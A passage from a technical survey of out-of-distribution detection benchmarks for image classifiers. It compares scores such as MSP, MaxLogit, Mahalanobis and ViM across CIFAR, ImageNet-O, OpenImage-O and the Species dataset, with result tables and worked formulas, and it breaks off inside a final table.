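The classifier's uncertainty about its own classes also affects detection. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network in the same way on each dataset, and it classified 95.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but only 77.3% of CIFAR-100 test images. Krizhevsky grouped the CIFAR-100 classes into superclasses, one of which contains maple, oak, palm, pine and willow, with the idea that classes in one group would be hard to tell apart. Suppose a CIFAR-100 classifier gives an image of an oak 45% for "oak" and 40% for "maple".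 It assigns at least 85% to trees, but its MSP is only 45%. If it gives an out-of-distribution image of a dog 70% for "wolf", MSP ranks the oak as more anomalous than the dog. Such errors are rarer with ten broad classes, because fewer similar classes share the probability.

Narrow classes should help in one way, because a network that has to separate wolves from foxes must keep details that a network with a single class for dogs can discard, and those details might help it notice a new canine. In the results above, any such benefit is smaller than the harm. CIFAR-100 has both more classes than CIFAR-10 and fewer training images per class (500 instead of 5,000), so we cannot tell from this pair how much each difference contributes to the harm.

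### The OpenOOD results

The broadest comparison of detectors on these datasets is in OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. They trained a ResNet-18 on each CIFAR dataset for 100 epochs and averaged the results of three runs. They set aside 1,000 ID test images and 1,000 outliers for choosing settings, so no method was tuned on the test outliers.

Their main results table gives MSP a near-OOD AUROC of 88.0% with CIFAR-10 as the training set and 80.3% with CIFAR-100, with standard deviations between runs of about 0.3 and 0.1 points. Each figure is an average over two near-OOD sets, which the paper's appendix lists as the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet, so neither is a score for the CIFAR pair alone. An average of 88.0% could mean 86% on CIFAR-100 and 90% on Tiny ImageNet, or the reverse.

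Tiny ImageNet, the second outlier set, weakens the control that the CIFAR pair offers. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, describes near-OOD sets as differing from the training data only in semantic shift. That is plausible for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which both come from Tiny Images, but Tiny ImageNet's photographs come from ImageNet and were reduced to 32×32 pixels by a different process. Yang, Wang and colleagues also had to remove test images that belonged to CIFAR classes: 1,207 of the 10,000 for CIFAR-10 and 2,502 for CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues give 1,203 for CIFAR-10 in their own version.

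With CIFAR-100 as the training set, MSP scores 80.3% on the "near" sets and 77.8% on the "far" ones, which consist of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes, so the labels do not match the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues assigned the labels for CIFAR by what the images show, and a network's confidence does not necessarily match a person's sense of what is similar.

Among methods trained only on ID images, rotation prediction has the highest near-OOD score in the table for CIFAR-10, at 92.7%. It trains the network to predict how far an image has been rotated as well as what it shows. For CIFAR-100, MaxLogit has the highest score, at 81.1%, less than a point above MSP. The table covers methods published up to 2023, and newer ones may do better. A later section examines transformers pretrained on larger image collections.

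Outlier Exposure, which fine-tunes the network on auxiliary outliers, reaches 94.8% for CIFAR-10 and 88.3% for CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues took the auxiliary images from other ImageNet classes, and they attribute the CIFAR-100 result to the images' resemblance to Tiny ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet makes up half of the near-OOD average, so the 8-point gain over MSP could come from a 16-point gain on Tiny ImageNet and none on CIFAR-10. On the far sets, Outlier Exposure scores 81.4% when trained on CIFAR-100, 7 points below rotation prediction.

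### Rankings that do not carry over

Researchers use small datasets partly because experiments on them take little compute, and they hope that methods that do well there will also do well on larger datasets. The near-OOD results of Zhang and colleagues give little support to that hope. Their table includes both ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K. Each training set in the next table has its own near-OOD sets, so only differences within a column are meaningful.

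| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 80.3% | 83.3% | 76.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 80.2% | 81.6% | 71.1% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.2% | 82.4% | 78.2% |
| Rotation prediction | 92.7% | 76.4% | 81.6% | 76.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 58.7% | 61.9% | 55.4% |

The nearest-neighbour score is 2.6 points better than MSP on CIFAR-10 and 4.9 points worse on ImageNet-1K. ASH sets most of the activations in a late layer to zero, adjusts the rest, and computes an anomaly score from the resulting logits. It is almost 13 points worse than MSP on CIFAR-10 but 2 points better on ImageNet-1K. A researcher who dropped every method that failed on CIFAR-10 would have dropped ASH, which has the highest ImageNet-1K score in the table.

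The change is gradual. From left to right, the nearest-neighbour score's lead over MSP goes from +2.6 points to −0.1, −1.8 and −4.9, while ASH's goes from −12.8 to −2.1, −1.0 and +2.1. The number of classes could explain this pattern, but four datasets are too few to establish that, and other things change too. Zhang and colleagues used ResNet-18 for the first three columns and a ready-trained 50-layer network, ResNet-50, for ImageNet-1K. The nearest-neighbour score had already fallen behind MSP on ImageNet-200, so the larger network cannot be the only cause of that reversal. ASH overtakes MSP only in the last column, where the network also changes, so the new network could explain part of its lead. The ImageNet-1K figures also come from a single network, so they don't show how much results would vary between runs.

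The ranking of methods also depends on which CIFAR dataset is used for training. Rotation prediction is 4.7 points better than MSP when the training set is CIFAR-10 and 3.8 points worse when it is CIFAR-100. Results in one direction are therefore a poor guide to results in the other, even with the same image size and network.

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, had already found that rankings of detection methods were unstable across small datasets. They trained ResNet-34, a 34-layer network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and tested it on outliers from these and four other datasets. They excluded two pairs of training and outlier datasets that shared many classes, leaving 16. They fixed all settings without using any outliers and counted how often one method had a higher AUROC than another. They then repeated the experiment with a tenth of the training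 images.

| Comparison | Pairs won with all training images | Pairs won with a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN against MSP | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis against MSP | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis against ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

No method won on every pair, and less training data turned the Mahalanobis score from the best of the three into the worst. Tajwar and colleagues explain this by the way the score is computed. With h(x) for the feature vector of an image, μᵢ for the average feature vector of class i, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together, the score is

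$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_i \,(h(x)-\mu_i)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_i)$$

Estimating Σ takes a lot of data. A ResNet-34 has 512 features at this point, so the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set is only 5,000 images. Tajwar and colleagues also tried a score without a covariance matrix, the average squared distance to 20 training images of the closest class. It beat the Mahalanobis score on only 4 pairs with all the data but on 10 with a tenth of it. Even when ODIN's and Mahalanobis's settings were chosen on the test outliers, Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 11 pairs with all the data but on only 6 with a tenth.

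These counts have weaknesses as evidence. A win by a tenth of a point counts as much as a win by twenty points. Six of the 16 pairs use the resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN released with ODIN, and Tack and colleagues later found that a resizing fault had added artificial noise to these images. Only two pairs set one CIFAR dataset against the other. Still, a comparison with OpenOOD v1.5 supports the broader conclusion. In OpenOOD v1.5, the Mahalanobis score does worse than MSP on both the near-set and far-set averages, for both CIFAR datasets. The two groups used different networks, training schedules and outlier sets, and they ranked the same two methods in opposite order.

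Tajwar and colleagues built two artificial datasets to show that such reversals do not depend on implementation details. Each has two ID classes of points on a plane, and on each they compare MSP from a linear classifier with the distance to the nearest training point. In the first dataset, the outliers lie far from all the training points and from the boundary between the classes. A linear classifier's confidence increases with distance from its boundary, so it is higher for every outlier than for any ID point. MSP therefore has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance score has 100%. In the second dataset, the outliers lie close to the boundary, with a few stray ID points near them. MSP has an AUROC of 100% because the classifier's confidence is lowest at the boundary, while the stray points reduce the distance score's AUROC to 32.5%.

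A pickup truck, which falls between automobile and truck, is closer to the second arrangement. MSP misses a wolf that the classifier confidently labels a dog, much as it misses the outliers in the first arrangement, but the wolf may also lie too close to the training images for a distance score to detect it. CIFAR-100 mixes outliers of these kinds with orchids and wardrobes, and which score performs better depends partly on the proportion of each.

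## ImageNet-1K against ImageNet-O

ImageNet-1K classifiers work on full-size photographs, so they need outliers other than CIFAR images. Researchers had tested out-of-distribution detectors for these classifiers on random noise, blobs, close-ups of textures, and scenes from the Places365 dataset. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) made the same objection as Ahmed and Courville, that some of these outliers can be detected from local image statistics alone. They built ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 photographs from outside ImageNet-1K's classes, and believed it was the first outlier set made for ImageNet classifiers.

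ImageNet-O is hard by design. An adversarial example is usually an image with small changes calculated to make a classifier fail. A natural adversarial example is an unaltered photograph that has the same effect, and a collection of them measures something like worst-case performance. Basart (2021), who co-wrote the ImageNet-O paper, says in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* that the purpose is to let researchers focus on the blind spots that remain in ImageNet.

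### How the images were selected

The method is called adversarial filtration, which means keeping only the real images that a chosen model gets wrong. Researchers had begun to build language datasets this way, and Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues say that nobody had yet applied it to images. They proceeded in four steps:

1. Download ImageNet-22K and delete everything that belongs to ImageNet-1K.
2. Run a ResNet-50 classifier for ImageNet-1K on the remaining images and record the MSP of each.
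3. Keep the images that the network assigns to an ImageNet-1K class with high confidence.
4. Select high-quality images from these by hand.

"Natural Adversarial Examples" gives no number for "high confidence". The paper's 15% limit applies to ImageNet-A, a companion set of 7,500 images that do show ImageNet-1K objects but that classifiers get wrong. That set excludes any image for which either of two ResNet-50 networks gave the correct class a probability above 15%. Without a threshold for ImageNet-O, nobody can repeat step 3 exactly, and the manual selection in step 4 would be hard to repeat in any case.

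ImageNet-O takes its outliers from ImageNet-22K, so the same procedure collected both the outliers and the training images, as with the CIFAR pair. This is an advantage of both benchmarks. The outlier classes include "verdigris", the green coating that forms on copper, and "photosphere", the visible surface of a star, neither of which is in ImageNet-1K.

Step 3 can also keep images that are not out-of-distribution. If a stray image in ImageNet-22K shows an object from an ImageNet-1K class, the network's high confidence is justified, but the filter still keeps the image. A later section covers how many such images remained after the selection by hand.

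### The 200 classes and the chance level

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues use 200 ImageNet-1K classes as the ID side of the test. They chose these classes to cover most of the dataset's broad categories, and they compute anomaly scores with a model that can classify those 200. The classes are mostly household objects, tools and food, such as corkscrews, mousetraps and bagels. Only 16 are animals and none are dog breeds, although ImageNet-1K has more than a hundred dog breeds. The ID side of the original test is therefore less varied than the full dataset and has fewer near-identical classes.

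They report AUPR with the outliers as positives. They don't argue for this choice, but the work they cite for the measure concerns tests in which one group is much larger than the other, as it is here. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so 200 classes supply 10,000 ID images. The chance level is the outliers' share of the test:

$$\frac{2{,}000}{2{,}000 + 200 \times 50} = \frac{2{,}000}{12{,}000} \approx 16.7\%$$

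This agrees with the 16.67% given in the paper. With all 1,000 classes, the ID side would have 50,000 images and chance AUPR would fall to 3.8%, so an AUPR on ImageNet-O means little without knowing which ID classes the test used.

The lowest possible AUPR is about 8.8%. A detector would get this score if it ranked all 2,000 outliers below all 10,000 ID images, since its precision at the k-th outlier would be k/(10,000 + k), and AUPR averages this over the outliers. Because the range below chance is narrow, a score one or two points below chance can reflect a ranking that is clearly worse than random.

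### The original results

ResNet-50, the type of network used for the filtering, has an AUPR of 16.2%, just under chance. The filter roughly removed the difference in confidence between the outliers and ordinary images, which is enough to make MSP useless as a detector.

Other networks of the time did little better. AlexNet, a much older design, scores 15.4%, DenseNet-121 scores 16.1%, and the VGG networks score between 16.6% and 16.8%. Larger networks score higher, as the next table shows for five families. The last two families are the most recent, and all are convolutional networks except DeiT, which is a transformer.

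| Family | AUPR, smallest version | AUPR, largest version | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (18 to 152 layers) | 15.2% | 18.0% | 2.8 |
| ResNeXt (50 to 101 layers, and wider) | 17.6% | 20.5% | 2.9 |
| Dual Path Network (68 to 98 layers) | 17.8% | 21.1% | 3.3 |
| Res2Net (50 to 152 layers) | 19.5% | 23.9% | 4.4 |
| DeiT (tiny to base) | 17.4% | 24.8% | 7.4 |

Changing the architecture could help more than adding layers. At 101 layers, ResNet scores 17.2%, ResNeXt 19.6% and Res2Net 22.7%. Switching from ResNet to Res2Net adds 5.5 points, twice the gain from making a ResNet more than eight times as deep.

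Squeeze-and-Excitation, a simple form of self-attention that lets a network reweight its own features, added 1.3 points to a 50-layer ResNet's score on ImageNet-O and about 0.7 to the scores of the 101- and 152-layer versions. (The text of "Natural Adversarial Examples" attributes a rise from 17.2% to 17.9% to ResNet-152, but its full results list those figures for ResNet-101.) The same change raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.2% to 6.2%. "Natural Adversarial Examples" also notes that progress was generally faster on the known classes.

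Changes in training did not help. A ResNet-50 with an extra output that learns to estimate the network's confidence scored 14.3%, almost two points below the plain network. A version that also learns to predict rotations has the same figures as the plain network on both ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A, to two decimal places. Two separately trained networks would be unlikely to agree so closely, so the entry may be a copying error. The paper also covers adversarial training, which exposes the network to deliberately perturbed images, and training on pictures repainted in the style of artworks. It gives no ImageNet-O figures for these methods and says only that they "hardly help".

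These results are now historical, but they still matter because the best of them, 24.8%, is only eight percentage points above chance, even though DeiT-base is a far better classifier than ResNet-50. The main dispute about ImageNet-O is how much of that failure is due to the networks and how much to the way the images were chosen.

### The selection effect

When images are selected because one model's MSP failed on them, that model must perform badly on them with MSP. Even an excellent detector would perform badly on a set built from its own mistakes. The result for any other model depends on how much its mistakes overlap with those of the filtering model.

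Suppose model A is wrongly confident on 100 of 1,000 candidate outliers. A researcher keeps those 100 as the test set and then tests three other models on them.

| Model | Mistakes among all 1,000 candidates | Mistakes among the 100 kept |
|---|---|---|
| A, which did the filtering | 10% | 100% |
| B, a close relative that shares half of A's mistakes | 10% | 50% |
| C, whose mistakes are independent of A's | 10% | 10% |
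| D, also independent but less accurate | 20% | 20% |

A, B and C are equally good on the candidates as a whole, yet their results on the test set run from 10% to 100%. D makes twice as many mistakes as B and still looks much better on the filtered images. When two models have the same error rate p, the second model's error rate on the kept images is

$$P(\text{second wrong} \mid \text{first wrong}) = p + \rho\,(1-p)$$

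where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. For B, p is 0.1 and the result is 0.5, so ρ is about 0.44. For C it is zero.

The same reasoning applies to two anomaly scores computed from one network. The filter used only MSP, so a score that uses other information has an advantage on ImageNet-O even if it is not a better detector in general.

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues reply, in effect, that the correlation is high. They stress that their images fool networks that weren't used for the filtering, and the near-chance results of DenseNet and VGG support this. But a weak network might have done badly on the unfiltered candidates too, so measuring how far failures transfer between networks also requires the same network's score on outliers that nobody selected for difficulty.

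### OpenImage-O

In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) built such a set for ImageNet-1K. They started from the test images of Open Images, 125,436 photographs collected from Flickr without a list of classes to search for. A classifier proposed the ten most likely ImageNet-1K classes for each photograph, and labellers saw the photograph next to the most similar image from each class. They marked it as an outlier if it belonged to none of the ten classes, and could also answer "difficult". At least two people judged each photograph independently, and the set contains only the 17,632 that both called outliers.

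OpenImage-O may include some photographs of ImageNet-1K objects, because the labellers see only the classifier's top ten classes for each photograph. If the right class ranks lower, they may accept the photograph as an outlier. The images also come from a different collection than the training images, so OpenImage-O controls for source less well than ImageNet-O does. However, nobody selected its images to fool a detector, which is an advantage over ImageNet-O.

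Wang, Li and colleagues compared nine anomaly scores on both sets, using all ImageNet-1K classes as ID. The table gives the AUROC of five of these scores on BiT, a 101-layer ResNet variant trained only on ImageNet-1K.

| Score | Information used | ImageNet-O | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Softmax probabilities | 57.1% | 84.2% |
| MaxLogit | Logits | 63.0% | 85.7% |
| Mahalanobis | Features | 80.4% | 83.1% |
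| Residual | Features | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| ViM | Features and logits | 83.9% | 91.5% |

Residual and Mahalanobis are the two worst of the nine scores on OpenImage-O but the second and third best on ImageNet-O. Residual is 24 points better than MSP on ImageNet-O and almost 4 points worse on the unfiltered OpenImage-O, so comparing them only on ImageNet-O would be misleading. The reversal is smaller with a second network, RepVGG, where Residual is 13.5 points ahead of MSP on ImageNet-O and 2.6 points behind on OpenImage-O.

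The way these scores work suggests a reason. The last layer of BiT turns a feature vector of more than 1,500 numbers into 1,000 logits, so some changes to the features leave every logit as it was. A filter that looks only at MSP cannot select on that lost information. Residual makes use of it. It finds the 1,000 directions along which the training images' features extend furthest, and measures how much of a new image's feature vector lies outside them. ViM combines this quantity with the logits. For ranking images, it is equivalent to

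$$s_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \alpha\,\lVert h^{\perp}(x)\rVert - \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

where h⊥(x) is the part of the feature vector outside the main directions and f_k(x) are the logits. The constant α puts the two terms on the same scale, so that the first term averages the same as the largest logit over the training images. An image looks anomalous if its features lie in unusual directions, if its logits are low, or both.

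Selection may not explain the whole reversal. Residual also leads MSP, by 97.7% to 79.8%, on a set of texture close-ups that nobody filtered against MSP. On iNaturalist photographs, it trails MSP by 76.8% to 87.9%. Some kinds of outlier seem easier to detect from features than from logits, and ImageNet-O may contain many of them.

Wang, Li and colleagues also measure how easily a dataset can be "hacked", meaning that a method suited to it can score far above the others. Their measure is the gap between the best AUROC and the average of all nine scores. The gap is 5.6 points on OpenImage-O, 6.1 on iNaturalist, 10.5 on the textures and 14.4 on ImageNet-O. This is weaker evidence of bias than the reversal, because a hard test can have a larger gap even if it is unbiased.

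Their results also support the reply that failures transfer. BiT was not used in the filtering, yet its MSP score drops from 84.2% on OpenImage-O to 57.1% on ImageNet-O. RepVGG's score drops from 85.1% to 61.7%. Other differences between the sets, such as outlier classes that lie closer to ImageNet-1K's, may explain some of this. Even so, drops of 27 and 23 points would be surprising if these networks' mistakes were independent of ResNet-50's. The objection and the reply are both right, since the images are hard for convolutional networks in general, but especially hard for scores that resemble MSP.

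### Hard cases and error rates

The same two sets show how misleading an ImageNet-O result is when read as an error rate in practice. MSP on BiT has an FPR95 of 96.9% on ImageNet-O, slightly worse than random flagging. Read that way, the detector would miss almost every unfamiliar object. On OpenImage-O its FPR95 is 73.7%, which is still poor, but it catches about a quarter of the unfamiliar objects.

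To estimate an overall error rate from ImageNet-O, one would need to know what share of the candidates passed the filter, how the detector performs on the rest, and how manual selection changed the mixture. Unfamiliar objects would also have to appear in practice about as often as they do in ImageNet-22K, and there is no reason to expect that.

ImageNet-O can show which of two detectors is better at flagging out-of-distribution photographs that ResNet-50 classifies with high confidence. The comparison is fairest when the filtering affects both detectors similarly, as with two sizes of one network scored by MSP, or two scores that both use features. It is least fair when one detector is MSP on a ResNet and the other uses a different score and architecture. DeiT-base's lead over ResNet-50 in the original results is hard to interpret because a transformer may detect outliers better, share fewer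 of ResNet-50's mistakes, or both.

### Results from 2025

Recent tests on ImageNet-O mostly use models very unlike ResNet-50. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with the class names, so it needs no training on ImageNet-1K. The table gives the results with all 1,000 classes as ID.

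| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 75.6% | 81.6% |
| MaxLogit | 77.9% | 77.2% |
| MCM | 79.5% | 75.9% |
| LogitGap | 81.3% | 72.4% |

MCM applies the MSP calculation to CLIP's similarities between the image and the class names. Energy combines all the logits into one number, which is the second term of the ViM formula. Liang, Hou and colleagues propose LogitGap, which subtracts the average of the other large logits from the largest, here using the top fifth of the classes. It improves on MCM by less than 2 points and still misclassifies more than 70% of the outliers as ID.

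Their AUPR figures of about 99% cannot be compared with the 16% to 25% in the original paper. With 50,000 ID images and 2,000 outliers, an AUPR that high is possible at these AUROC values only if the ID images are the positives, in which case chance is 96.2%. Results also depend on the choice of ID classes. When Liang, Hou and colleagues reduced the ID set to 100 classes, MCM's AUROC on ImageNet-O rose from 79.5% to 90.9%, and the share of outliers that passed as ID fell from 75.9% to 48.6%.

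Tuning the wording CLIP uses for each ImageNet-1K class, with four labelled images per class, gave 79.8%, about the same as MCM without tuning. Another few-shot method, which also learns from artificial outliers made to resemble the ID images, scored lower, at 68.4%.

For BiT, ImageNet-O was by far the hardest of the four outlier sets that Wang, Li and colleagues tested, with an MSP score 23 points lower than on the next hardest set. It is no longer the hardest for CLIP, where MCM scores 79.5% on ImageNet-O, 78.3% on ImageNet-OOD and 73.6% on NINCO, the last two being newer outlier sets for ImageNet-1K. One possible explanation is that CLIP shares few of ResNet-50's mistakes. Another is that CLIP's training captions included many of ImageNet-O's classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues anticipated a similar problem in 2019, when they asked researchers to train only on ImageNet-1K because training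 on ImageNet-22K would make the test trivial.

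## ImageNet-22K against Species

ImageNet-O cannot test a classifier trained on all of ImageNet-22K, because its outliers come from ImageNet-22K. Most other familiar outlier sets have a similar problem. Nearly 22,000 classes cover a large share of the things people photograph, so few public image collections are still unknown to a model trained on them. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues report that more than 1,000 of these classes overlap with CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. In the slides for their conference talk, Hendrycks and colleagues call it invalid to pretrain a network on ImageNet-22K and then use a CIFAR dataset as the outliers. (A later section covers the transformers that other researchers tested in this way.)

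Biologists have named far more species than ImageNet has classes, so wildlife photographs can supply classes that ImageNet-22K lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues used such photographs to build an outlier dataset called Species, which they presented in 2022 at ICML, a machine learning conference.

### The construction of Species

The Species images come from iNaturalist and show 1,316 species that have no class in ImageNet-22K. Hendrycks and colleagues used a program to rate the technical quality of each photograph and discarded those below a cutoff. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then flagged poor or irrelevant images. This left 714,379 images in ten groups, from amphibians to protozoa.

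The species labels are probably good. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, consider iNaturalist's labels very reliable because experts curate them. They also mention that its photographs often show an animal's traces or remains instead of the animal. The crowd workers could remove such images as irrelevant. But neither cleaning step involved checking for other objects in the picture. For example, a photograph of an unlisted fish in an angler's hands also shows a person, and ImageNet-22K has a class for people.

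Species comes in two versions. The first is for testing pretrained ImageNet classifiers, with every Species image as an outlier. The second divides the images by species, so that ecologists can train a classifier on some species and test whether it detects the rest as outliers. Its ID images and outliers come from the same website, so it is as closely controlled as a held-out split. The published results use the first version, in which the ID images and outliers come from different sources.

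### ImageNet-21K-P

The networks in the original experiment were trained on ImageNet-21K-P, a processed version of ImageNet-22K that Ridnik, Noy and colleagues (2021) describe in *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses*. The full dataset has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes, some with thousands of images and others with ten or fewer. Ridnik and colleagues removed every class with fewer than 500 images. This cut almost half of the classes but only 13% of the images, leaving 11,221 classes and 12,358,688 images.

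They also set aside 50 images per class for validation, a total of 561,050, because the full dataset has no official split, and resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels. The networks tested on Species were therefore trained on about 11,000 classes, half the number that the name ImageNet-22K suggests. The smaller number of classes does not invalidate the test, because species absent from the full dataset are also absent from any part of it.

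The processing did not make the labels mutually exclusive. ImageNet-21K-P has classes at eleven levels of the WordNet hierarchy, including very broad ones such as "animal", "plant" and "food". Each image has only one label, which is not always the most specific one. Ridnik and colleagues show two photographs of cows, one labeled "cow" and the other "animal".

This makes the boundary of the training classes less clear than in ImageNet-1K. A newt in Species is an outlier because its species has no class in ImageNet-21K-P, but "animal" would still be a correct label for it.

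### Results by group

Hendrycks and colleagues tested a convolutional network (TResNet-M), a transformer (ViT-B-16), and a network that uses neither convolution nor attention (Mixer-B-16). They used the validation images of ImageNet-21K-P as the in-distribution data. The table gives the mean AUROC over the ten groups of Species.

| Network | MSP | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|
| TResNet-M | 54.6% | 63.2% |
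| ViT-B-16 | 53.7% | 61.9% |
| Mixer-B-16 | 54.7% | 62.5% |

MaxLogit is about 8 to 9 points better than MSP with every network, but its best mean is only 13 points above chance. The choice of network matters much less. The transformer is slightly the worst of the three with both scores, although gaps of about a point between single networks may be random. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that simply scaling up transformers does not make detection trivial, but their Species results include only one size of transformer, so the results don't show how detection changes with size.

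The experiment also covers only two anomaly scores. Hendrycks and colleagues ran into numerical errors when they tried the Mahalanobis score with 1,000 classes. They left out ODIN because its settings need tuning for each source of outliers, and they lacked the computing power to train ImageNet-21K networks with other methods. Other scores, such as a nearest-neighbour score, might do better or worse on this pair.

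The means conceal a large spread. The next table gives the size of each group and the AUROC with TResNet-M.

| Group | Species | Images | MSP | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibians | 79 | 31,411 | 40.1% | 48.3% |
| Arachnids | 48 | 11,575 | 45.6% | 54.6% |
| Fish | 208 | 111,377 | 40.6% | 55.5% |
| Insects | 189 | 116,635 | 46.8% | 54.9% |
| Mammals | 96 | 24,244 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Molluscs | 211 | 119,465 | 44.5% | 51.9% |
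| Fungi | 202 | 163,049 | 66.0% | 76.8% |
| Plants | 176 | 120,089 | 68.4% | 75.8% |
| Protozoa | 46 | 15,072 | 72.9% | 81.6% |
| Microorganisms | 61 | 1,462 | 76.3% | 82.4% |

MSP averages 44% on the six groups of animals and 71% on the other four. The other two networks have the same pattern, with every animal group below 50% and every other group above 63%. MaxLogit raises both averages by a similar amount, to 53% and 79%. Hendrycks and colleagues describe MSP as not much better than random, which is true of its mean over all ten groups but not of its average on the four non-animal groups.

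In the paper's results table, MaxLogit wins on every outlier set with all three networks, with two exceptions. On mammals, MSP leads by 0.1 points with ViT-B-16 and by 1.8 points with Mixer-B-16. The paper's text, however, describes MaxLogit as winning in every case.

### AUROC below 50%

An AUROC below 50% means that the detector ranks most pairs of an outlier and an ID image in the wrong order. TResNet-M with MSP has an AUROC of 40.1% on amphibians, so it usually assigns higher confidence to an amphibian from a class it was not trained on than to an image from its own classes.

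Reversing the sign of the score would not solve this. It would raise the figure for amphibians to 59.9% but lower the one for fungi from 66.0% to 34.0%, and an operator cannot know beforehand which kind of outlier will appear.

Several features of the test could push the scores for animals below chance. An unfamiliar frog may look so much like a familiar one that the network gives it the familiar frog's label with high confidence, as when a CIFAR-10 classifier labels a wolf a dog. The ID images come from thousands of varied classes, many of them easy to confuse, and the network may have low confidence on a large share of the images. Hendrycks and colleagues also removed poor photographs from Species, which may contribute because clear photographs tend to produce confident answers.

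None of these explanations has been tested directly. A broad class alone is not enough to cause the problem, because MaxLogit scores 75.8% on plants even though ImageNet-21K-P has a class for plants as well as one for animals.

### Why similar classes hurt MSP

Hendrycks and colleagues attribute MSP's weakness to similar classes splitting the probability, as oak and maple did in a CIFAR-100 classifier. MSP can therefore flag an ordinary image as out-of-distribution, a problem MaxLogit avoids.

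Take a classifier with 1,000 classes. An ID image fits two similar classes, whose logits are both 10, and all its other logits are 0. An outlier fits one class moderately well, with a logit of 8, and its other logits are also 0. The top probabilities are

$$\text{ID image: } \frac{e^{10}}{2e^{10}+998} \approx 0.49 \qquad\qquad \text{outlier: } \frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+999} \approx 0.75$$

MSP gives the ID image an anomaly score of −0.49 and the outlier −0.75, so it wrongly ranks the ID image as more anomalous. MaxLogit gives them scores of −10 and −8, which is the right order. MaxLogit uses only the strength of the best match, so other classes that match equally well don't affect its score.

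The harm in this example comes from the similar classes and not from the number of classes as such. With K classes, of which m share the top logit a while the rest have logits of 0, the top probability is

$$\text{MSP confidence} = \frac{e^{a}}{m\,e^{a} + (K-m)}$$

If an image fits m classes equally well, its top probability can never exceed 1/m. Raising K to the 11,221 classes of ImageNet-21K-P, with the logits unchanged, gives the ID image a top probability of 0.40 and the outlier 0.21. MSP now correctly ranks the ID image higher, because the thousands of small terms in the denominator reduce the weaker match's probability more. If the ID image fits five similar classes instead of two, its top probability falls to 0.18, below the outlier's, and the order is wrong again. In practice, a larger list of classes usually contains more similar classes.

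The overlapping labels of ImageNet-21K-P can have the same effect. Ridnik and colleagues follow WordNet upwards and find five correct labels for one picture of a swan: swan, aquatic bird, bird, vertebrate and animal. A network with a single softmax over all classes could split its probability evenly among the five, giving each at most 20%. Ridnik and colleagues propose training with a separate softmax for each of the eleven levels of the hierarchy, so that raising the probability of "swan" no longer lowers that of "animal".

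MaxLogit also has a weakness, because it ignores the split in probability that can help MSP detect a pickup truck. If a CIFAR-10 classifier gives a pickup logits of 9 for both "automobile" and "truck", the pickup's MaxLogit score is −9, so it looks more familiar than a truck from CIFAR-10 whose top logit is 8.

### Evidence for the explanation

Hendrycks and colleagues checked their explanation with another score, called KL matching. They average the softmax outputs of all the validation images that the classifier assigns to a class k, which gives a typical distribution d_k for that class. The anomaly score of a new image is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, between its own softmax output and the closest of these averages:

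$$s_{\text{KL}}(x) = \min_k \, \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,d_k\,\big]$$

If terriers always split their probability among several breeds, the split is part of the typical distribution and no longer makes a new terrier look out-of-distribution. With ImageNet-1K as the training set, KL matching has a mean AUROC of 88.7%, compared with 87.2% for MaxLogit and about 85% for MSP. This is consistent with split probability being the reason MSP performs worse.

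Yang, Gebhardt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the computation needed for KL matching grows with the square of the number of classes. The method compares each image with one distribution per class, and each distribution has one entry per class. The distributions have a million entries in total for 1,000 classes and about 126 million for ImageNet-21K-P.

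A second piece of evidence comes from photographs with several correct labels, such as a person on a horse. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of such photographs with only 20 classes, and used 20 other classes from ImageNet-22K as outliers, including dolphins, sunflowers and croissants. MSP had an AUROC of 74.2% and MaxLogit 90.9%. So a gap of almost 17 points can arise even with very few classes when an image can have more than one correct label. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MSP because the networks were trained to give a separate yes-or-no answer for each class, not to produce softmax probabilities.

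### MSP and MaxLogit as the number of classes grows

Hendrycks and colleagues found a gap of only 0.14 points between the two scores on the CIFAR-10 setup from the Outlier Exposure experiments. They argue that small datasets had hidden how useful MaxLogit is. The table includes that result alongside their larger ones. Each training set has its own outliers, so only the differences between the two scores are worth comparing across training sets.

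| Training set | Classes | MSP | MaxLogit | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90.08% | 90.22% | 0.14 |
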